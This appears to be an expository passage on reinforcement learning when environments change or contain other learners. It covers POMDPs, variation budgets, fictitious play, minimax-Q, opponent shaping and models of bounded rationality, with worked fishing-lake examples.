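Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, often stores old experiences and trains on them repeatedly, much like the deck of cards. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments*, changed the friction and joint damping of a simulated running robot halfway through training. One common method more often replays experiences that the network predicts badly, but after a change these are often the obsolete ones. This method earned an average reward of about 5,200 soon after the largest change, compared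 with 11,800 when nothing changed. A method that more often replayed old experiences whose value the change had barely affected reached about 9,900.

### Partial observability

So far the agent has known which state it is in. A *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, drops this assumption. It is a tuple $(S, A, P, R, \Omega, O)$, where $S$, $A$, $P$ and $R$ are the same as in an MDP, $\Omega$ is a set of observations, and $O(o \mid s', a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

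If two states look alike, an agent that reacts only to its latest observation has to treat them alike. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, point out that such an agent may fail to act optimally even if it knows the best action for every state. One remedy is a *belief state* $b$, which gives the probability of each state in light of the history. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

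$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_{s} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'',a)\,\sum_{s} P(s'' \mid s,a)\, b(s)}.$$

Suppose the east lake can be full or depleted, and switches from one to the other overnight with probability 0.1. A full lake gives a poor catch on 20% of days and a depleted one on 80%. The agent is 75% sure that the lake is full. The possibility of an overnight switch lowers this to $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$ for the next day. That day's catch is poor. The probability of a full lake and a poor catch was $0.70 \times 0.2 = 0.14$, and that of a depleted lake and a poor catch was $0.30 \times 0.8 = 0.24$. The agent should therefore now be $0.14/(0.14 + 0.24)$, or about 37%, sure that the lake is full.

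The agent sees less than in an MDP, but $P$ and $R$ are still fixed and do not depend on the agent's policy. The belief contains everything in the history that helps predict the future, so beliefs are the states of a larger MDP with its own Bellman equation. However, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and computing them requires knowing $P$ and $O$.

An agent that doesn't keep beliefs would see the laws of this lake appear to change from time to time. A POMDP can therefore represent some changing worlds as fixed, if the changes follow a fixed pattern.

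Q-learning sometimes works without the Markov property and without beliefs. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) extends Q-learning's convergence guarantee to some environments in which the state leaves out relevant history. The guarantee holds if each action has the same optimal value after every history that the agent treats as the same state.

### Change without a purpose

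When the pattern of change is unknown, theorists limit its total amount instead. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, give the rewards and transition probabilities a time index and add up their largest changes from each step to the next:

$$B_r = \sum_{t} \max_{s,a} \big|R_{t+1}(s,a) - R_t(s,a)\big|, \qquad B_p = \sum_{t} \max_{s,a} \sum_{s'} \big|P_{t+1}(s' \mid s,a) - P_t(s' \mid s,a)\big|.$$

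These totals are the *variation budgets*. A reward that falls from 1 to 0 overnight uses as much of the budget as one that falls by 0.01 on each of 100 days.

*Dynamic regret* measures performance by comparing the agent's reward at each step with the best long-run average possible if that day's laws lasted forever. This is a stricter standard than ordinary regret, which compares the agent with one policy for the whole period. The agent at the empty lake earns 0 a day when it could earn 1 in the west, so its dynamic regret grows by 1 every day it stays.

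A simple strategy is to forget everything and start again every $K$ steps. Ignoring constants, learning a fixed environment for $K$ steps typically adds regret of about $\sqrt{K}$, so the $T/K$ periods in $T$ steps add about $T/\sqrt{K}$ in total. Data also go out of date as the environment changes within a period. On each of the period's $K$ steps, this adds regret of at most about the change during that period. If the environment changes by at most $\Delta$ in total, this adds up to at most about $K\Delta$ over all periods. The best $K$ makes these two amounts roughly equal, which gives $K = (T/\Delta)^{2/3}$ and regret of about $\Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

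In *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a bound of this form for a version of Q-learning with scheduled restarts. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on the powers of $\Delta$ and $T$ in the worst case. If the reward at each step is at most 1, and we ignore factors for the size of the problem, the bound on regret over a million steps with a budget of 1 is about 10,000, or 1% of the largest possible reward. With a budget of 1000, it is 10%. If the budget grows in proportion to $T$, so does the bound, which then no longer guarantees anything. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) reports the same limit for *restless bandits*, whose options keep changing state even while the agent isn't using them.

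Using only recent data can go badly wrong. Many learning algorithms are optimistic, meaning that they act on the most favourable model that fits their data. Cheung and colleagues showed that a model fitted to a window of recent data can make some states seem almost unreachable, even though they were easy to reach under every law that held. They solve this by widening the range of models the algorithm can choose from. The resulting algorithm achieves regret of order $(B_r+B_p)^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, even when it isn't given the budgets.

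Scheduled restarts also discard useful knowledge. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) restarted the learner only when its recent rewards suggested that relearning would help. They also raised each old estimate only as far as its true value could have risen under the budget, instead of resetting it to the maximum. Their methods cut dynamic regret by up to 91% in simulations.

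Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, presented a general method for achieving the best rate without knowing how much the world changes. Whether an algorithm can do this is now less certain than it seemed, because Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, report an error in the proof that they see no way to repair. The proof conditions on an event that alters certain probabilities, but keeps using the old ones. Gerogiannis et al. also calculate that the method's test for changes could not be triggered in their experiments until after more than $10^{19}$ episodes.

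Their own algorithm regularly takes random actions for an episode and uses the results only to check whether the laws have changed. If they have, it restarts the learner. For $N$ abrupt changes in $T$ episodes, its regret grows as $\sqrt{NT}$, which matches a lower bound that Gerogiannis and colleagues prove for abrupt changes. The guarantee requires enough time between changes to detect each one, and some minimum chance that random actions reach every state. The algorithm also earned the most reward in all their tests, though most of the tests violated these conditions.

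All these models still exclude many environments. Cheung and colleagues require that the agent can always get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time, so no mistake is permanent, and their model can't represent a boat that can sink for good. In the models of Mao and colleagues and Gerogiannis and colleagues, a sunken boat would be afloat again at the start of the next episode.

Cheung and colleagues still assume that the laws change independently of the agent's policy. Suppose the east lake ran out because the agent fished it for 1000 days. If the state included the fish stock, this would be an ordinary MDP, and a good policy might give the lake time to recover. If it doesn't, dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for a lake that is already empty, so an agent that moves west on day 1001 has almost no regret, even though it emptied the lake itself. Another learner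 that adapts to the agent also violates the assumption.

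## Environments that contain other learners

When several agents learn in the same world, each is part of the others' environment. Each agent's environment therefore changes whenever another agent learns something, even if the rules of the world stay fixed. Maisonhaute and colleagues note that reinforcement learning algorithms still typically assume a stationary environment, so most have no built-in way to handle this kind of change.

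### How a fixed game becomes a changing environment

Suppose a rival boat owner joins the agent on the two lakes. Each day the rival either fishes in the east or carries cargo through the canal between the lakes. When the rival fishes, the agent's daily catch in the east falls from 2 to 0.5. When the rival carries cargo, the boat blocks the canal, and the agent can't change lakes that day. Fishing in the west still earns 1.

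This is a Markov game with fixed rules. If the agent knows the rival's policy $\pi_2(b \mid s)$, which gives the probability of the rival's action $b$ in state $s$, it can average that action out of the rules:

$$\bar P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi_2(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a,b), \qquad \bar R(s,a) = \sum_b \pi_2(b \mid s)\, R(s,a,b).$$

The result is an ordinary MDP, called the *induced MDP*. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves that whatever policy the agent follows, every sequence of states and actions is as likely in the induced MDP as in the game, and the expected return is the same. The proof requires that the other agents keep their policies fixed during each episode and choose actions based only on the current state.

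If the rival fishes on 20% of days, the agent earns an average of $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 2 = 1.7$ a day by fishing in the east, and an attempt to change lakes succeeds with probability 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, staying in the east forever is worth 17. From the west, trying to cross until the canal is free is worth 10.9 and staying is worth 10, so the agent should head east.

Then the rival learns that fishing earns more than cargo and starts to fish on 80% of days. Fishing in the east now earns the agent only 0.8 a day, and crossing succeeds with probability 0.8. Staying in the east is worth 8, while leaving for the west is worth 8.8. The agent's best policy has changed from staying to leaving, although the lakes, the canal and the rules have not changed.

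The induced MDP can change only as fast as the other players' policies do. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between the rival's old and new policies, meaning the largest change in the probability of any set of its actions in any state. Malenfant shows that the transition probabilities for any state and action then change by at most $2D$ in total, and the expected rewards by at most $2D$ times the largest reward. Here $D$ is 0.6, and the crossing probabilities change by 1.2 in total, the maximum the bound allows.

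These changes would use up the variation budget of a non-stationary MDP, but they may also be a response to the agent. The rival may have started fishing because the agent had left the east lake empty.

### Fictitious play and Shapley's counterexample

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, treats the other players as stationary, because it responds only to how often they have taken each action. That would be sensible if they chose their actions at random with fixed probabilities, but when everyone uses fictitious play, each player's choices depend on what the others have done.

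The players' frequencies still converge to an equilibrium in some games, including two-player zero-sum games, games where two players have two actions each, and games where all players receive the same reward. But convergence can be extremely slow. The mathematician Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that in zero-sum games the error shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$ over $t$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found games with $n$ actions in which the error can shrink as slowly as $t^{-1/n}$. With ten actions, halving the error then takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

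In 1964, Shapley found a game in which fictitious play never converges. Two players each pick A, B or C. The first player earns 1 by picking the same letter as the second. The second earns 1 by picking the letter after the first player's, with A coming after C. In the only equilibrium, both players pick each letter a third of the time.

Suppose both start with A. The second player sees the first picking A and moves to B. The first keeps picking A until B has become the second player's most frequent choice, then moves to B too. The second player later moves to C, the first follows, and the cycle continues forever. Each stage lasts longer than the one before because the players have to outweigh an ever longer record of past choices. Shapley calculated that the stages grow by a factor of about 1.47 each time, or 9.9 over a full cycle of six stages. Each stage therefore makes up about a third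 of the history when it ends, so the frequencies never settle.

Although play fails to converge, the players do better in the cycle than in equilibrium. Exactly one of them earns 1 in every round of the cycle, whereas their combined payoff in equilibrium averages 2/3.

Shapley proved that the same failure occurs in a class of games whose payoffs have the same ordering, however the players break ties. He suspected that it requires a mixture of coordination and competition. Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007), in *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games*, gradually varied the payoffs of Shapley's game and found that the regular cycle breaks down into chaotic play, with the players switching back and forth a huge number of times.

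### Minimax-Q and the soccer experiment

In a zero-sum game, the agent doesn't have to predict the opponent. It can look for a policy that does well against any opponent, as Shapley's stochastic games already allowed for players who know the rules. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), turned this into a learning method. *Minimax-Q* keeps a separate estimate for each combination of state $s$, own action $a$ and opponent's action $o$, and after each step it updates

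$$Q(s,a,o) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a,o) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s,a,o).$$

Minimax-Q differs from Q-learning only in the extra column for $o$ and in how it values a state. Q-learning takes the best entry, while minimax-Q finds the mixture of actions with the best worst case, which requires solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

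Littman tested it on a simple version of soccer. Two players choose moves at the same time on a 4-by-5 grid, and the program carries out the moves in random order. A player with the ball loses it by trying to enter the other player's square. Carrying the ball into the goal scores a point. A defender can block any predictable attack forever by standing where the attacker wants to go, so a good attacker has to randomise.

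Littman trained four learners for a million steps each, with each learner choosing a random action 20% of the time. Two used minimax-Q and two used Q-learning. In each pair, one trained against a random player and the other against a copy of itself. Littman then froze the four policies and tested them against a random player and a hand-built player with simple rules for scoring and blocking. He also trained a new Q-learner, the "challenger", against each frozen policy to beat it.

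| Method | Training opponent | Wins against random player | Wins against hand-built player | Wins against its challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The last column is the most informative. A frozen policy gives its challenger a stationary induced MDP, the kind of problem Q-learning is designed for. Both policies from Q-learning were predictable, and neither scored against its challenger. The minimax-Q learners were much harder to exploit, but they won fewer than half their games. A perfect minimax policy would have won half, so they had not finished learning after a million steps.

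Littman attributed the Q-learner's 76.3% against the hand-built player to luck rather than to an advantage of Q-learning. That learner happened to have found a perfect defence against this player, and a slightly different opponent might have reversed the result. Caution also made the minimax-Q learners slower to finish games. Against the random player, they finished 6,500 and 7,200 games in 100,000 steps, compared with 11,300 for the Q-learner that had trained against a random player.

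In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman reported that he and Csaba Szepesvári had later found conditions for convergence that minimax-Q satisfies. He also discussed objections to the experiment. An agent that keeps learning may not need to randomise, because it can change any habit that an opponent starts to exploit. An uncooperative training opponent may also keep the learner away from much of the game, leaving it unprepared for the test. Littman still thought it reasonable to want a policy that holds up after learning stops. He was less confident about games that aren't zero-sum, and doubted whether they have a meaningful general solution.

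### Independent and joint-action learners

Agents that share a reward have no conflict of interest, but they still have to coordinate. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) compares two kinds of learner in repeated games with a shared reward. An *independent learner* estimates the value of each of its own actions and ignores the other player. A *joint-action learner* estimates the value of every combination of actions, predicts the other player's actions by fictitious play, and uses both to calculate the expected value of its own actions.

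In the simplest game, two players earn 10 if they choose the same one of two actions and 0 otherwise. Both kinds of learner favoured actions with higher estimates and gradually explored less. Over 100 trials, independent learners soon coordinated, settling on each action about half the time. Joint-action learners were only slightly faster. They had more information, but they averaged it into one number per action before choosing, and that number was close to what an independent learner estimates directly.

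A harder game gives each player three actions. The pair earns 10 if both choose the first or both choose the third, and 2 if both choose the second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, they receive a penalty. All other combinations earn 0. Early on, both players choose more or less at random. With a penalty of 100, the first action then earns $(10 + 0 - 100)/3 = -30$ on average and the second earns 0.67, so both players learn to choose the second and settle for 2. Against a partner who chooses at random, the second action has the highest average whenever the penalty exceeds 8.

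Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds of learner eventually reach an equilibrium in these common-reward games if their step sizes and exploration shrink in the right way. As exploration shrinks, each player's environment becomes more stable, but a bad equilibrium also becomes hard to leave, since both players would have to experiment at the same time.

Joint-action learners can use their extra information if they explore differently. One method gives extra weight to the reward an action would earn if the partner responded in the best way. With a penalty of 10, learners using this method reached the outcome worth 10 in every trial, while those using ordinary exploration sometimes settled on the outcome worth 2. Independent learners can't use this method because they don't separately estimate the reward they would get when the partner cooperates.

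### Bandits without assumptions about the rewards

Unlike all these methods, an *adversarial bandit* does not depend on any idea of how the other player behaves. In each round the agent chooses one of $k$ actions and sees only the reward for that action. An adversary may set the rewards to any values between 0 and 1.

The standard algorithm is Exp3, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002. It keeps a weight $w_i$ for each action, starting at 1, and chooses action $i$ with probability

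$$p_i = (1-\epsilon)\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\epsilon}{k},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small share of random exploration. If action $i$ earns reward $x$, its weight changes to

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{k}\cdot\frac{x}{p_i}\right),$$

and the other weights stay the same. Dividing by $p_i$ corrects for how rarely the agent tries an action. An action with probability 0.1 shows its reward only one time in ten, but then counts ten times as much, so the estimate is right on average.

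Regret here is the total reward of the best single action minus the agent's total reward. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a regret bound of $\sqrt{7Tk\ln k}$ for Exp3 with $k$ actions over $T$ rounds. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 312, or 0.03 per round. The bound holds for any sequence of rewards, including one chosen by an adversary that reacts to the agent.

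But the bound means little when the adversary reacts to the agent. Suppose the agent and an opponent repeatedly play a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each can cooperate or defect. They get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. The opponent plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move.

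Over 100 rounds, an agent that always defects scores 0 in the first round and −2 in each of the other 99, for a total of −198. Ordinary regret measures how much better it would have done by cooperating in every round if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. Since the opponent defected from the second round on, cooperating would have scored −298, so the agent has no regret. But an agent that always cooperated would actually have scored −100, because the opponent would have cooperated too.

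Arora and colleagues therefore propose *policy regret*, which lets the opponent react to the alternative. If $r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)$ is the reward in round $t$ after a given sequence of actions, the two definitions are

$$\text{ordinary regret} = \max_y\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_{t-1},y) - r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)\big],$$

$$\text{policy regret} = \max_y\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(y,\ldots,y) - \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t).$$

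The agent that always defects has a policy regret of 98.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. One opponent might give the agent no reward forever if its first action was Left, and a reward of 1 per round otherwise. Another might do the reverse. An agent that doesn't know which one it faces has at least an even chance of losing all future reward in the first round against one of them.

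The situation is better if the opponent remembers only the last $m$ actions. Arora and colleagues run an ordinary bandit algorithm in blocks of $\tau$ rounds. The agent repeats one action for a whole block and then gives the algorithm the average reward. Only the first $m$ rounds of each block still reflect earlier actions, so the average is close to what the action would earn permanently. If $R(J)$ is the algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

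$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

Long blocks reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For Exp3, the best block length $\tau$ grows like $T^{1/3}$, and the policy regret then grows like $T^{2/3}$. Tit-for-tat depends only on the agent's previous action, so over a million rounds each block lasts about 47 rounds. The main term of the bound is then 0.043 per round on a scale from 0 to 1. Always defecting loses 0.33 per round on that scale, so the agent must learn to cooperate most of the time.

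Policy regret in this form still compares the agent's earnings only with what it would have earned by repeating one action. In the matching game, against the learner that plays the opposite of the agent's most frequent choice, repeating either action earns almost nothing, while alternating can earn 1 per round. An agent could therefore have no policy regret against this learner and still miss nearly everything it could have earned.

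### Opponent shaping

If the other player is learning, the agent can also try to influence what they learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method for this, known as LOLA. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the numbers that determine the two players' policies, and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. A *naive learner* changes its own numbers in whatever direction increases its return fastest, treating the other player as fixed. For player 2, this step is

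$$\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V^2(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A LOLA agent tries to increase its return after the opponent has taken this step, $V^1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$. A first-order approximation gives the update

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V^1\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V^2,$$

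where $\delta$ is the agent's own learning rate. The first gradient is the ordinary naive one. The extra term multiplies how much the opponent's policy matters to the agent by how much the agent's policy alters the direction of the opponent's learning.

As a toy example, let $x$ be how strongly the agent rewards cooperation and $y$ how much the opponent cooperates, with $V^1 = 2y - x$ and $V^2 = y(3x-1)$. Rewarding cooperation directly lowers $V^1$, so the naive gradient is −1 and a naive agent would reduce $x$. LOLA's extra term is $2 \times 3 \times \eta$, or 3 if $\eta = 0.5$. The total is +2, so a LOLA agent increases $x$, which makes cooperation more attractive to the opponent.

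Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible result of the previous round. In 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting and earned −1.98 per round on average. Pairs of LOLA agents earned −1.06, and 81% of the policies they learned were consistent with tit-for-tat. Another test paired agents that used different methods, including a second-order version of LOLA that models the opponent as a LOLA agent.

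| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A player does better with LOLA than with naive learning, whether its opponent uses naive learning or LOLA. Switching to the second-order version against a LOLA agent doesn't help. Foerster and colleagues didn't test opponents that search for weaknesses by other means, but they expected that some might exploit LOLA.

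LOLA also needs to know the opponent's parameters. In a game where two players collect coloured coins and hurt each other by taking the other's colour, LOLA agents that knew these parameters took their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to infer the opponent's policy from its behaviour, this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that ignore colour.

LOLA models the other agent as a naive learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each predicts the other's next step wrongly. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. LOLA agents may even move away from stable outcomes where naive learners would stay.

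Later methods address different parts of this problem. Stable opponent shaping blends LOLA with a simpler look-ahead method that has strong convergence guarantees. COLA looks for update rules that predict each other correctly. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) limits how much the policies' behaviour changes in each step, so that the result depends less on how the policies are parameterised. *LOQA* (2024) models the opponent as a Q-learner instead of a gradient learner.

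*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this line of work up to 2024 and found that the methods often still assume, at least implicitly, that the other agents aren't trying to shape anyone themselves. Adding another level of look-ahead repeats the mistake one level up, because an opponent with the same method also looks one level further. The paper turns instead to Bayesian agents that predict each other and themselves.

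### How long learned behaviour survives

Shaping isn't always possible, and an agent may simply want to know how long something it has learned will remain useful while others keep learning. Malenfant derives a guarantee for patterns of behaviour, such as "fetch the key, then open the door". The *coverage* of a pattern is the share of successful episodes in which it appears. The agent's own policy stays fixed, so any change in coverage comes from the other players, or peers. With one peer, the argument goes as follows:

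1. Suppose each update changes the peer's action probabilities by at most $d$, and an episode has at most $L$ steps. After $E$ updates, the probability of any set of episodes has changed by at most $\varepsilon = LdE$.
2. Coverage counts only successful episodes. If the agent originally succeeded with probability $p_0$, the coverage has fallen by at most $\varepsilon/p_0$. When only 10% of episodes succeed, a change that affects 1% of all episodes can remove the pattern from a tenth of the successful ones.
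3. If the coverage started at $m$ above the level the agent requires, it stays at or above that level as long as

$$E \le \frac{m\,p_0}{L\,d}.$$

Suppose a pattern appears in 95% of successful episodes, and the agent requires at least 80%. If half of all episodes succeed, episodes last at most ten steps, and $d$ is 0.0001, the guarantee covers 75 updates. Since $d$ is usually proportional to the peer's learning rate, the guarantee lasts at least twice as long if the peer learns half as fast. The margin $m$ is essential because if the agent requires a pattern to appear in every successful episode, any change, however small, may disqualify it.

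This is only a lower limit, because a peer that has stopped learning might leave the pattern intact forever. For an upper limit, Malenfant has to assume that the peer's updates keep eroding the pattern at some minimum average rate. In one example, a peer either keeps a route open or diverts the agent, and the peer's reward is 1 higher when it diverts. If the peer starts by keeping the route open 80% of the time and has a learning rate of 0.1, the two limits imply that this share will fall below 50% after 25 to 235 updates. Calculating the peer's learning directly gives about 65 updates.

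Malenfant tested the theory in a small corridor game that allows exact calculation. As predicted, the pattern's lifetime was almost exactly inversely proportional to the peer's learning rate. Two larger studies, with designs fixed in advance and 64 runs each, tested whether falling coverage gives early warning of failure. In a control task, falling coverage predicted failures with an average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for how well a warning signal ranks cases) of 0.59, compared with 0.36 for falling rewards. Intervening when coverage fell earned 0.994, almost as much as intervening with perfect foresight, while intervening when rewards fell earned 0.458. In an image-recognition task, the advantage was much smaller, with an average precision of 0.38 for falling coverage and 0.35 for a simpler signal.

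Neither of those studies involved other learners. The only larger test that included them used a foraging game with eight pairs of agents. In that test, the measure Malenfant had chosen in advance was less precise than falling rewards (0.53 against 0.74). A different measure, the drop in coverage over three successive checkpoints, reached a precision of 0.97, but Malenfant chose it after seeing the first result and evaluated it on the same eight pairs. The bound also doesn't establish whether the agent can still carry out the pattern. A peer might make success very rare while leaving the pattern just as common among successful episodes.

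## Assuming that other actors are rational

An agent can learn what another player does by watching, but this takes time, and the player may change in the meantime. If the agent knows what the other player wants, it can instead work out what they would sensibly do, even in situations it has never seen. To do this, it must assume something about how well the other player reasons. These assumptions range from the other player always choosing the best response to open-ended uncertainty about what other actors think.

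### Exact best response

The most demanding assumption is that everyone else always chooses the best available action. When this assumption is false, how much harm it does depends on whether the players' interests conflict. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which an AI moves first and a human second.

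In the first game, the human wants the AI to earn as little as possible. The AI goes right, where it expects the human to limit it to 3. If the human makes a mistake, the AI gets 7. An agent that prepares for the worst can only gain from an opponent's mistakes. In the second game, both players receive the same payoff, so a partner's mistakes hurt both. The AI goes left because the best joint result, 8, is there, but if the human then takes the wrong branch, both get 1, the lowest payoff in the game.

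Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why programs trained by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, beat human experts at Go without playing against a human in training.

### Noisy choice

A weaker assumption is that people usually choose the better option, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Economists call this *quantal response*, and AI researchers call it *Boltzmann rationality*. If $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person choosing, then

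$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q(b))}.$$

The number $\beta \ge 0$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the rival boat owner on the two lakes values fishing at 2 and carrying cargo at 1. With $\beta = 0$ the rival fishes on 50% of days, with $\beta = 1$ on 73%, and with $\beta = 3$ on 95%. As $\beta$ grows, the rival approaches an exact best response.

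Only differences in value matter, so the rival would make the same choices if the options were worth 102 and 101. Tripling every value has the same effect as tripling $\beta$. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't distinguish strong preferences from careful decisions.

The formula's prediction also depends on how the modeller lists the options. If the rival has two equally good nets and the modeller counts fishing with each as a separate action, the probability of fishing at $\beta = 1$ rises from 73% to 84%. Laplace's rule had the same problem when the farmer split wet years in two.

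In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the *quantal response equilibrium*, in which players choose noisily and each player's probabilities follow the formula, given the probabilities of the others. Suppose the agent plays the matching game against an opponent who earns 1 for a mismatch, but a match on Left now pays the agent 3. In the Nash equilibrium the agent still picks Left half the time, because the opponent could exploit any other mixture. In the quantal response equilibrium with $\beta = 1$ for both players, the agent picks Left 66% of the time, because its larger payoff for matching on Left directly raises its probability of choosing Left.

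### Limited depth of reasoning

Players in a quantal response equilibrium make mistakes but still correctly predict the probabilities of each other's actions. *Level-k* models don't require correct predictions. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on.

The usual test is the *beauty contest*, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to a fraction $p$ of the average wins. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) sets the level-0 choice at 50, so a level-$k$ player picks $50p^k$. With $p = 2/3$, players at levels 1 to 3 pick about 33, 22 and 15. Everyone picks 0 in the only equilibrium, but someone who picks 0 in a group of level-1 players will lose, because the target is about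 22.

That study compares language models with 132 students and 130 professionals in a two-player version of the game. The smaller number always wins in this version, because the target is below the midpoint of the two choices. Zero is therefore a safe choice whatever the other player does, and someone who picks 20 has probably missed this. The two-player version is therefore weaker evidence than the larger game of what people expect of each other.

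Researchers also apply the theory to language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes these models as players with a static level. People may expect more of them. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that people expect LLM opponents to be both rational and cooperative.

### Beliefs about beliefs

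A level-k player is certain that everyone else reasons exactly one step less. The *interactive POMDP* (I-POMDP), introduced in 2005, lets the agent be unsure how the others reason, what they know and what they want. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) starts from an ordinary POMDP, in which other actors appear only as noise in the transition probabilities, and adds a model of the other agent to the state. An interactive state is a pair $(s, m_j)$, where $s$ is the physical state and $m_j$ is a possible model of agent $j$.

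Some models of another agent $j$ are simple rules, such as picking each action with a fixed probability. Others, the *intentional* models, contain $j$'s beliefs and preferences and assume that $j$ acts optimally given those beliefs. They resemble Harsanyi's types, but the theory describes one agent's point of view and doesn't involve finding an equilibrium.

After each step, agent $i$ updates its belief as follows:

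1. For each model of $j$, predict which action $j$ took.
2. Predict how the two actions changed the physical state, and give more weight to the possibilities that explain $i$'s own observation.
3. Predict what $j$ observed, and update the beliefs inside the model as $j$ would have done.

In symbols, if $i$ took action $a_i$ and observed $o_i$, the new belief is

$$b_i'(s', m_j') \propto \sum_{s,\, m_j} b_i(s, m_j) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m_j)\, P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\, O_i(o_i \mid s', a_i, a_j) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s', a_i, a_j)\, \mathbf{1}[m_j' = U(m_j, a_j, o_j)].$$

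Here $U$ is the update that turns $j$'s old model into the new one, and the last factor is 1 if that update produces $m_j'$ and 0 otherwise. If $j$ also has beliefs about $i$, computing $U$ requires a model of how $i$ updates, which may contain another model of $j$, and so on.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's example is a game with two agents and two doors. An agent gains 10 for opening the door that hides a prize and loses 100 for opening the one that hides a tiger. It can also listen, which reduces its payoff by 1 and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger is again equally likely to be behind either one. Starting from even odds, an agent that hears two growls from the left can be 97% sure that the tiger is there, provided the tiger hasn't moved between growls. Opening the right-hand door is then worth about 6.7 on average.

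Suppose the agent treats the other as noise that opens each door with probability 0.1 per round. The tiger may have moved between the growls, so the agent is only 95% sure where it is, and opening the door is worth 4.8 on average. An agent that models the other as rational can rule out that the tiger moved. If the other also starts from even odds and plans one step ahead, it won't open a door after a single growl, because doing so would be worth −6.5 on average. The tiger therefore stayed where it was, and the agent can be 97% sure again.

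Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi limit the nesting to a finite level because no computer could run an agent with unlimited nesting. A fully optimal agent would have to model the other agent's model of itself, and this self-reference causes problems similar to those behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In the finite version, a level-0 agent treats other agents as noise, a level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 models, and every calculation ends at level 0.

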